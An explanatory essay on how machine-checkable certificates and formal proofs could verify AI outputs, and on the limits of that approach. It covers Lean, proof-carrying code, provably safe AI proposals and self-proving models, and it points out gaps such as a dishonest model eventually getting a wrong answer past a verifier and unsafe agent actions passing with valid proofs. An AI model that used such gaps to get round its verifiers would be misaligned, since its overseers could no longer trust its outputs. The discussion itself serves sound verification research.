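# The limits of machine-checkable certificates for AI outputs

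## How a machine-checkable certificate works

A machine-checkable certificate is data that accompanies an answer and lets a small program confirm the answer without trusting its source. Computer scientists developed the idea as a defence against faulty software. Under several AI safety proposals, AI systems would attach certificates to the programs they write, the theorems they state or the actions they propose. For many problems, checking an answer is quick and exact even when finding one is slow, hard and unreliable, so an unreliable finder does little harm. The consulting mathematician John Cook observes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI system that is right nine times in ten could be very valuable, provided someone can identify the wrong answers.

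A *claim* is what the AI system asserts in ordinary language, such as "this program never loses a customer's data". A *formal statement* is the claim rewritten in a language with exact rules, so that a program called a *checker* can accept or reject a proof of it. The checker works only on formal statements, so people have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim.

### Certifying algorithms

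The user of an ordinary program supplies an input x and gets back an output y, but usually cannot tell whether a bug has made y wrong (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010, *Certifying Algorithms*). A certifying algorithm returns a witness w along with y. The checker reads x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

Suppose x = 8051 and the question is whether x is composite, meaning a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The output y is "composite" and the witness w is the pair 83 and 97. The obvious way to find the pair is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until the division succeeds at 83, the twenty-third prime. The checker does one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, and accepts. Much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty of this search for numbers several hundred digits long, but the multiplication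 still takes a laptop far less than a second.

If the program had sent 83 and 96 as the factors of 8051, the checker would have got 7968 and rejected them. The rejection would not show that 8051 is prime, only that the answer or the witness was faulty. The checker never accepts a false "composite", because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give a prime. Logicians call this property soundness. The checker also has completeness, because every composite number has factors that could be submitted. Neither property helps verify the output "prime", which needs a different kind of witness.

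A witness can also show that an output is the best possible. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Division confirms that 18 goes into both numbers, 14 times and 11 times, but does not rule out a larger common divisor. The extended form of Euclid's algorithm also gives two multipliers, 4 and −5, such that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. A user can follow this without knowing how Euclid's algorithm found the multipliers, or why such multipliers always exist. McConnell and colleagues insist that, besides having a simple checker, the user must understand why an accepted witness proves the output.

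The paper's opening example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. The witness for "yes" is such a colouring, and the witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of links. The colours would have to alternate along that loop, so two linked points would have the same colour where it closes.

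A certificate covers one output at a time, and checking it doesn't require examining the program that produced the output. If the program fails on the next input, the check will fail too and the user will find out. This is appealing in practice because it may be feasible to prove a checker correct even when proving a large program correct for every input is not. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives a formal proof that the checker accepts exactly those triples in which w is a valid witness. Certificates are even more appealing for neural networks, which nobody can verify line by line. But someone has to devise a witness first. McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and say that for many problems none is known.

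### The elliptic-curve seeds

An AI result from October 2026 shows the same bargain on a question that people cared about. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The curves over prime fields have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p), and the standard derives b by putting a 160-bit number, the seed, through a scrambling function called a hash. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. The hash prevents a designer from choosing b directly, but a designer who secretly knew of a rare kind of weak curve could still try seeds until one produced such a curve. Suspicion grew because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee responsible for the seeds, remembered hashing a joke, something like a request that he and a colleague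 get a raise, but people who searched for the sentence didn't find it.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the seeds came from timestamps, not from a sentence. Somebody had used the computer's clock to start an ordinary random number generator from the C programming library, and the seeds are its output. According to Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude guessed that the seeds came from a 1990s library generator, noticed that in some seeds the top bit of every 32-bit word was zero (a 1 in 5,810 coincidence), recovered the generator's hidden state with a technique from lattice mathematics, and ran the generator backwards to its starting point.

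Checking requires none of that. For the most widely discussed curve, P-256, the certificate consists of two numbers, 871696354 and 1842. The checker starts the generator from 871696354, the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, cuts its output into 20-byte strings, and confirms that the 1,842nd is the published seed. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting the procedure in another programming language, getting the same seeds, and then paying the bounty he had offered three years earlier. The probability of a match by luck is about 1 in 2¹²¹, because two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and allowing about 2¹³ strings for each gives 2³⁹ attempts at hitting one particular value among 2¹⁶⁰.

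The rerun settles where the seeds came from, but it is only indirect evidence that there is no backdoor. Somebody could have picked the second at which to start the clock. Valsorda calculates that choosing any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable strings after it, gives about 2³⁰ possibilities, or 30 bits of freedom. That rules out a method of rigging the seeds described by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, which needed 70 bits. It does not rule out a weakness that affects one curve in a million, since a million tries use only 20 bits. More than 25 years of attacks on these curves have not turned up such a weakness, which is good evidence that none exists, but not something that a script can confirm.

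The 876th string of the P-256 run would also have given a usable curve, but whoever ran the program skipped it. About half the usable seeds were skipped in this way, and nobody has worked out why. Owen notes that most of the curves' base points, the fixed points from which users compute their public keys, also remain unexplained. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes that the researchers showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor", which is a stronger claim than the computation supports. Owen reports that Anthropic concluded that a deliberate backdoor has become much less plausible. That seems right, because rerunning the script does not by itself show that the curves are safe.

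### Proof assistants

Multiplying two factors or rerunning a generator checks a claim about one particular object. Most interesting statements, such as "the square of every odd number is odd", cover infinitely many objects, so they can't be checked case by case. They need a proof, and for a machine to check it, the proof has to be formal, with every step spelled out down to the basic rules of logic. People or AI systems write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples, and mathematicians mostly use Lean.

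Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, introduces the system, which he designed, with an example much like this one:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The word `def` begins a definition, here of `odd`, which applies to any `n` of type `Nat`, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). `Prop` means that `odd n` is a proposition, something true or false that one can try to prove, rather than a yes or no that the computer works out. The content of the definition follows the `:=` and says that there exists (`∃`) a number `k` such that n = 2k + 1. In the last line, `theorem` introduces a named result. The formal statement, `odd 3`, is between the colon and the `:=`, and everything after the `:=` is the proof. The angle brackets contain a witness, 1, and the evidence that it works, which `by decide` tells Lean to obtain by calculating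 that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the 1 were replaced by a 2, Lean would reject the theorem, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

A person who receives this file has to read the definition and the formal statement but can skip the proof. The name `three_is_odd` proves nothing. If the definition of odd had been `n = 2 * k`, Lean would have accepted a theorem called `four_is_odd`.

Real proofs run to thousands of steps, so authors use search procedures called tactics, or an AI system, to fill in the detail. These tools don't need to be reliable, because the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks every step against the rules and rejects any proof that breaks them. Kernels have had bugs, though rarely, and Lean has several independently written kernels that can check the same proof.

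Every proof also starts from axioms, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones: that two propositions which imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects can be treated as a single object, and the axiom of choice. An author can add more, and a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof while work continues elsewhere. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, with a warning, but any theorem that depends on it is unproved. Anyone given a Lean proof should run the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on and reveals any use of `sorry`, even an indirect one.

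Compression software shows how a theorem of this kind differs from a witness for a single output. To check that a program has compressed one file without damage, a user can decompress it and compare the result with the original. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a C compression library, into Lean and then proved that decompression recovers the original data at every compression level, for every input smaller than 1 GiB (1,024³ bytes). The size limit is part of the formal statement, so the theorem doesn't cover larger files.

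### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked out how a program from a stranger could come with a proof of its safety. Necula and Lee designed the scheme for operating systems that must run other people's code, and described it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gave the theory and a longer case study.

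The consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes a safety policy that sets out what the code may do, such as which memory it may read, and what must hold when it starts and finishes. A fixed procedure then turns the code and the policy into one logical formula, the verification condition. If this formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer and the consumer both compute the formula. The producer then has to prove it, which may take a lot of work, and the consumer uses it to check that the proof in the package is for the right formula. Once the proof passes, the consumer can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

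This leaves the hard work to the code's producer, who wants to be trusted. A digital signature would identify the code's author, but honest programmers make mistakes. With a proof, the consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the code or whether someone altered it in transit, because altered code either fails the check or is still safe. The consumer has to trust only the proof checker and the soundness of its own safety policy.

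In Necula's main example, the foreign code is a short assembly-language routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only valid memory and return an integer. It doesn't require that integer to be the sum, so a routine that always returned 0 would pass.

### How cheap proofs became

The weak point of this arrangement used to be the cost of the proof. Cook describes formal proofs of correctness as too tedious and expensive to be economical unless an AI system can write them, and by 2026 AI systems could. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. still needed human help whenever its AI got stuck on the prime number theorem. By January 2026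 Josef Urban had 130,000 lines of formalised textbook topology after two weeks. In March Math Inc. formalised the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, and in May a group at Meta covered a large part of 26 textbooks. In September Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the run used about six billion tokens of model output. The agents wrote as many lines every half hour as one person on the Kepler project did in a year. Lines are a poor measure, since people pruned the 24-dimensional proof from 500,000 lines to 200,000, but no plausible correction closes a gap of that size. The Fermat proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its formal statement matches the one in mathlib, Lean's main library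 of human-written mathematics.

### From the claim to the world

A cheap proof is still only one link in a longer chain, which runs as follows:

claim → formal statement → proof → checker → running program → world

Cook looked into collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme, a case that shows all the steps a certificate depends on. The claim is that the software keeps a drone from hitting things. Somebody has to turn this into a formal statement about positions and speeds. Any difference between the two is a specification gap, which the checker cannot detect because the claim is not part of its input. The proof then has to establish that exact statement, and the checker has to be sound. McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, verifying a program also means verifying the processor, the operating system and the compiler, since a proof about the program's text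 is worth little if the machine runs something else. All the software and hardware that must work correctly for an accepted certificate to mean anything is called the trusted computing base.

A kernel checks every step of the proof, but the match between the claim and the formal statement may be checked only by one person reading it. De Moura expects AI systems to write the proofs and the code and even to draft the specifications, the formal statements of what a program must do, but he still leaves it to a human to read the specifications and confirm that they say what was meant. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than the proof assistant is to fail. His collision-avoidance software had a formal guarantee, but it held only for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, and he notes that the software would be unnecessary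 if aircraft flew that way.

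## What AI systems are being asked to prove

Anyone who wants certificates for AI outputs has to choose which claims to certify. These range from ambitious claims, such as that an action will not harm anyone, to modest ones, such as that a particular program ran on a particular input. Certificates for modest claims are easier to produce, but they leave the recipient more work in judging whether the output is right or safe.

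### Safety proofs from systems nobody understands

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the observation that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore demand a safety proof for every action an AI system recommends, and check it without understanding how the system works or what its goals are. The checker can also be simple. One for the proof assistant Metamath takes 300 lines of Python.

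Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends Necula's proof-carrying code from operating systems to anything dangerous. Graphics processors, DNA synthesisers and drones would contain secure hardware that checks a proof of safety before the machine can act. In one scenario, a terrorist group has an AI system design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. The plan would block the group at each stage because none of the machines would work without a proof. AI systems may write the code and the proof but never the checker. People keep control of the specification, with AI help. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed code will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Other AI systems would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software.

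The obvious difficulty is writing the specification, since nobody has a formal definition of a DNA sequence that is safe for humans. Tegmark and Omohundro put off requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with ones they consider easy to write down, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But that requirement doesn't exclude a thief who uses a stolen password, because the password is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro also list trustworthy sensors, tamper detection and a theory of verified hardware as unsolved problems.

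"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that building systems with proven safety properties is probably the only way to keep very capable AI under control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that way. The argument works for a fully described finite machine, but the proof could be too long for anyone to write down, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰. An engineer's failure to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

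The software part of the plan has moved quickly. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems given a formal specification could write both the program and its proof 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Neither result is the kind of proof Tegmark ultimately wants, which would show that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

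### Guaranteed Safe AI

Drawing a conclusion about harm from a proof about code requires a description of the world in which the code runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this description a separate component of its framework, called the world model. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally as a proof certificate that others can audit.

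Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, for instance that an insulin pump never delivers more than 5 units in an hour. The patient needs to avoid dangerously low blood sugar, and proving that the pump won't cause it requires a model of how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model, where possible, to allow for everything that could really happen and more. If the model allows exercise to as much as double the effect of a dose, and the real factor never exceeds 1.5, the proof covers every patient. But if exercise triples the effect in some people, the proof is still logically valid but doesn't guarantee their safety.

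Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" broadly. It can mean a formal proof that covers all inputs, or a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, they also accept an estimate of such a limit, provided the estimate converges with more computation. That estimate could still be far off when someone relies on it, so anyone who receives a "guarantee" under this framework should first ask which kind it is.

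The framework leaves open who writes the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide how much risk to accept through collective deliberation. They concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work of this kind since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The original aim was to show that AI could help run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a process that verifies the AI's output before anyone uses it.

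ARIA has since given up the gatekeeper aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised models because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published in May 2026 as the new programme director, Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for that strand went into tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

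A programme that set out to certify what AI does to the physical world has turned first to software, because the world model can be much smaller there. It plans to address power grids, transport and medical devices later. One kind of certificate for such physical systems is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system settles down. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap d between a room's temperature and its target every minute. Then d² drops to a quarter of its value each minute, and one line of algebra proves this for every starting temperature without simulating each one. For complicated systems, an AI system can search for the function and a small checker can confirm it. The proof applies only to the modelled room, so it may not hold if the real room has an open window that the model leaves out.

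Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore builds tools to help people write and audit them.

### Proof-carrying output

Some specifications are already close to exact because a government has written them as rules. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system return each answer with a proof that the answer follows such a rule, an approach it calls proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a predicate φ, a test that takes signed inputs x and an AI output y and returns 1 or 0. The pair (x, y) is *φ-compliant* if and only if φ(x, y) = 1. The test must be decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and gives the result.

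In an invented example, a tax authority charges 20% on income above £12,000 and publishes this rule as a formal specification, φ. A taxpayer gives the AI system a signed statement of income of £30,000, and the system returns a tax bill of £3,600 with a proof that 0.2 × (30,000 − 12,000) = 3,600. The taxpayer passes both to an independent validator, which checks the proof with established software such as Rocq. Before filing the return, the taxpayer makes a cryptographic commitment to the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time, and records it on a ledger whose past entries nobody can change. The commitment fixes these contents without showing them, and the taxpayer reveals them only if there is an audit.

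Since φ is decidable, the validator could in principle compute the tax itself and ignore the proof, and for a rule this simple that would be easier. The proof is useful when the test is slow to evaluate. Avni and colleagues say their main contribution is the ledger, which stops anyone from claiming after a dispute that they had relied on a different rule, answer or validator.

The working examples cover tax computation, autonomous-vehicle compliance and the transparency of recommendations. The vehicle rules involve measurements over time, such as "the car stays below 50 km/h for the next ten seconds", and are written in signal temporal logic, a language for such statements. The recording of these measurements must have a fixed length, and other rules may refer only to collections of bounded size, so that the check always ends.

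Avni and colleagues put the authenticity of inputs, the correctness of specifications and free-form prose out of scope. Each exclusion matters even in the tax example. If the taxpayer really earned £35,000, the right bill is £4,600, but a bill of £3,600 is still φ-compliant with the signed statement. If a programmer at the tax authority typed 21,000 instead of 12,000, a bill of £1,800 would pass and the correct £3,600 would fail. If the AI system also wrote a letter explaining the return, the certificate would not cover it.

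### Self-proving models

A developer can also train a model to prove its own answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out that accuracy is an average, so a model that answers 90% of test questions correctly gives no guarantee about the question a user has just asked. Their *self-proving* model answers the question and then has to use an interactive proof to convince a fixed program, the verifier, that this particular answer is correct.

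In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions that depend on random choices. A standard example is proving that two networks of points and links are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. If they were the same, the relabelling would be a simple witness, but it is much less clear what could witness a difference. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so any prover is right only half the time. A prover that can only guess has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, a little under one in a million, of getting 20 answers right in a row. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that this combination of randomness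 and interaction lets a verifier confirm claims for which no short written proof is known.

Two numbers describe a self-proving model. The soundness error δ is the largest probability with which any prover, however powerful or dishonest, can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. The model's error ε is the probability that it fails to convince the verifier, averaged over the inputs it is likely to receive. The verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ, so the model's answer is correct with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. This result appears as an exercise in lecture slides from MIT.

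Suppose ε is 10%, δ is 1 in 2²⁰ and users ask a million questions. An ordinary model with 90% accuracy gives 100,000 wrong answers, mixed in with the right ones. With the self-proving model, the verifier rejects about 100,000 answers, and users know which ones. They should expect less than one mistake among the answers it accepts. If people start asking unusual questions, ε may rise, making the model less useful. But δ stays the same because soundness holds for every input, as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* puts it.

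However, δ is the probability that a wrong answer passes, not the probability that an answer that passed is wrong. If a model gave only wrong answers, one would sometimes pass, and every answer that passed would be wrong. A dishonest model allowed about a million attempts has a better than even chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. A record of the conversation also may not convince anyone else. In the network example, someone who sees the transcript later has to trust that the coin tosses were random and hidden from the prover.

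The person who writes the verifier also writes the formal statement, because the verifier defines what counts as a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-made verifiers, so they can be used only for problems that someone can define exactly. A person cannot simply take the verifier's place, because the theory assumes an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas human reviewers make mistakes (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

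Other safety researchers have studied debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and develops proofs that need only one model. That model can be arbitrarily dishonest, but the claim must still have an exact definition.

### The computation around a language model

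Most questions people ask language models have no exact definition of a correct answer. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) addresses the question of how far a product matches a patent by certifying the ordinary calculations around the model but not the model's own judgements. A language model breaks the patent into parts and scores the match for each, and Lean checks the arithmetic that combines the scores. Koomullil compares the result to a verified calculator, which guarantees the sum but not the figures the user typed in.

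*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) extends the design to other uses of language models, with an example from medicine. A tool recommends a drug, splits its reasoning into claims and reports 95% support from the evidence. One of those claims is that the patient's kidney function is within the range allowed for the drug, but the drug's official label contradicts it. A score that counts only support hides this contradiction, so Koomullil's version also adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer if the total is above a threshold. Lean's kernel checks that the program has applied this rule correctly.

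A machine-learning model still classifies which claims the evidence contradicts. The Lean proof includes these classifications as named assumptions in its list of axioms, where a reader can see and reject them. In a test on a public set of questions with planted contradictions, the system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch as many. Koomullil does not claim that a certified diagnosis is correct. Proving that would require a formal description of the world. The system cannot catch a false answer that the model repeats consistently and that the retrieved documents also contain.

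His test on agents shows that an action can be unsafe even when its proof is valid. An agent proposed actions on a computer's files, and Lean allowed each one only with a proof that it met stated conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenters had planted, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no harmless deletions. The other third of the unsafe actions got through with valid proofs because the conditions did not cover them. The log did at least show which conditions to extend.

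*PAGR* (2026) applies a similar rule to retrieval, the step in which a system looks up material before answering. The system may use a fact inferred from several documents only if a checkable witness shows that the inference followed a stated policy.

### Cryptographic proofs that a rule or a model was applied

Koomullil's checker needs access to the data. If the data are private, or the computation is too long to repeat, a checker can verify a short cryptographic proof instead. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes using such proofs for the actions of AI agents. The system's operator sets a policy, and a compiler turns it into equations. The agent attaches a proof that the equations hold to its action, and the recipient checks the proof before allowing the action.

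The translation uses 0 for true and any positive number for false. The statement s = t becomes (s − t)², which is 0 only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that are never negative is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is. Suppose that an agent may refund only the price a customer paid, and only with the approval of employee 1 or employee 2. If r is the refund, p the price and a the approver's number, the policy is

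(r − p)² + (a − 1)² × (a − 2)² = 0.

A £40 refund on a £40 purchase, approved by employee 2, gives a total of 0 and passes, while a £45 refund on the same purchase gives 25 and fails. The cryptographic proof can let the payment system check that the total is 0 without showing who approved the refund.

If employee 2 is defrauding the company, the refund still passes. Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise or that the compiler is free of bugs, and that mathematics and cryptography alone cannot close this gap. An implementation is still in progress. Short proofs of this kind are usually what cryptographers call *arguments*. *VRMaaS* (2026) explains that a proof in the strict sense resists even a cheat with unlimited computing power, while an argument resists only those with realistic amounts.

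Related methods certify that a given program or model ran. *Neural Interactive Proofs* uses the term *proof of inference* for evidence that a given model produces output y from input x. *VRMaaS* applies the idea to a rented reward model, which scores other models' answers during training, and ties those scores to a fixed set of weights. Under the proposal in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent that needs to determine a drug dose would run an approved calculation and prove that it ran exactly the code that auditors had registered.

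With such a proof, a customer who pays for a large model can detect that the provider has swapped in a cheaper one, and a regulator can confirm that the model in use is the one it examined. But none of these proofs shows that the answer is right. If M is the model and f the function that gives correct answers, a proof of inference establishes that y = M(x), while the user wants to know whether y = f(x). A model that is wrong a tenth of the time can supply a valid proof with every wrong answer. A proof of the dose calculation has the same limit. If the approved code multiplies body weight in kilograms by 2 mg, a 70 kg patient should get 140 mg. If someone enters the weight in pounds, 154, the code returns 308 mg, with a valid proof that it ran correctly.

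The table sets the proposals against the kind of claim that each would certify.

| Proposal | Claim covered | Who writes the formal statement | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems (Tegmark and Omohundro) | Code, hardware and actions meet a safety specification | People, with AI help | Harms missing from the specification |
| Guaranteed Safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Effects in a world model stay within accepted risk | Ideally, society through deliberation | Whatever the world model leaves out |
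| Safeguarded AI since May 2026 (Ammann) | Software first, later physical systems, meets a specification | People and AI together, with human audit | Errors in the specification or assumptions |
| Proof-carrying output (Avni and colleagues) | One output follows a published rule, given signed inputs | A named authority | Free prose, false inputs, wrong rules |
| Self-proving models (Amit and colleagues) | One answer to an exactly defined problem is correct | Whoever writes the verifier | Questions with no exact verifier |
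| Pipeline certificates (Koomullil) | Calculations on a model's outputs are correct | The pipeline's designer | Whether the model's outputs are true |
| Certificates of validity (Gabbay) | One action satisfies a formal policy | The policy's author or the system's operator | Whether the policy is right |
| Proofs of inference (*Neural Interactive Proofs*) | A given model produced this output | The designer of the proof scheme | Whether the output is right |

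## Deciding whether a claim can have a certificate

Some true claims have no certificate for an AI system to provide. The logical form of a claim is the best early guide to whether it has one. An example is enough to show that something exists, but a claim about every case, such as every future step of a program, needs a proof, and there may not be one.

### Halting and running for ever

A program starts from 27 and stops when it reaches 1. At each step it halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The number 111 is a certificate that this program halts, because a checker can run the program for 111 steps and confirm that it has stopped. Every program that halts has a certificate of this kind, though the run may be too long for anyone to repeat.

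Suppose a program starts from 7, keeps adding 2 and stops at the first even number. It never halts, but running it for a billion steps shows only that it hasn't halted yet. A certificate that it never halts can use an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that the number is odd. The checker has to confirm that 7 is odd, that adding 2 to an odd number gives an odd number, and that the program doesn't stop at odd numbers. These three facts cover infinitely many steps. But someone has to find the invariant, and no method finds a proof for every program that runs forever.

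Many safety claims, such as "This agent never deletes a file outside its own folder", cover every step the agent will ever take. A log of one such deletion would refute this claim, but no log can establish that it is true.

Many mathematical conjectures can be restated as the claim that a particular program never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, that tests each even number from 4 upward and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its table of rules has only 25 rows, called states. Proving that it never halts is exactly as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. Another machine, with 744 states, encodes the Riemann hypothesis in the same way.

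### Turing, Rice and Gödel

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always finish and correctly determine, for every program P and input x, whether P halts on x. If such a program H existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs H to determine whether P halts when given its own text. D then loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about this case and therefore cannot exist.

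Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can read the text of an arbitrary program and always finish with the correct answer about whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the text itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine has at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting.

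The proof turns a question about halting into a question about behaviour. Suppose the property is "never prints the password". Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x without printing P's output, then prints the password if P halts. The new program has the property exactly when P runs forever on x, so a perfect detector of password leaks would solve the halting problem.

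Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has proofs that a program can check, then there are statements it can neither prove nor refute. Turing's result leads to a similar conclusion about halting. Suppose a formal system with checkable proofs proved every true claim of the form "P never halts on x" and no false one. A program could then alternate between running P on x and searching through the system's proofs. Eventually P would halt or the proof would turn up, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, any such system that proves no false claims of this form must leave some true ones unproved.

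Gödel also proved that no such system can prove its own consistency. For example, Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts.

A stronger system, such as ZF with the extra axiom "ZF is consistent", can prove some statements that ZF can't. The stronger system can't prove its own consistency either, but mathematicians can add another axiom stating that it is consistent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts Turing's discovery that repeating this process eventually proves any true statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers, if each step is well chosen. But no mechanical test can always recognise which ways of continuing are valid. An unfamiliar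 axiom in a certificate may be legitimate, but the recipient needs a reason to believe it, which the checker can't supply.

### One program and all programs

Safety is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem implies that every procedure for verifying it fails on some program. The theorem doesn't imply that any one program defeats every procedure, so it doesn't support the common inference that nobody can verify an AI system. For example, the theorem covers the program that starts from 7 and keeps adding 2, but a three-line proof shows that this program never halts.

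The Busy Beaver problem shows how far case-by-case proof can go. It asks for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the answer for n = 5 is 47,176,870. They had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and they checked all the results in Rocq. No single method could work for every machine, so the collaboration wrote many specialised programs, which *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) calls deciders. Each decider answers HALT, NONHALT or, when it cannot settle the case, UNKNOWN.

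Most of the deciders that Blanchard and colleagues used for the final proof search for a generalised invariant, which is a set of situations that includes every one the machine visits, that the machine's rules never lead out of, and in which it never halts. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into an infinite loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate one by one. For another, the Rocq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

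The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 608 six-state machines as still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. They include Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a problem similar to asking whether the halve-or-triple program above reaches 1 from every starting number. Nobody knows whether Antihydra halts, or whether the usual axioms are enough to prove the answer.

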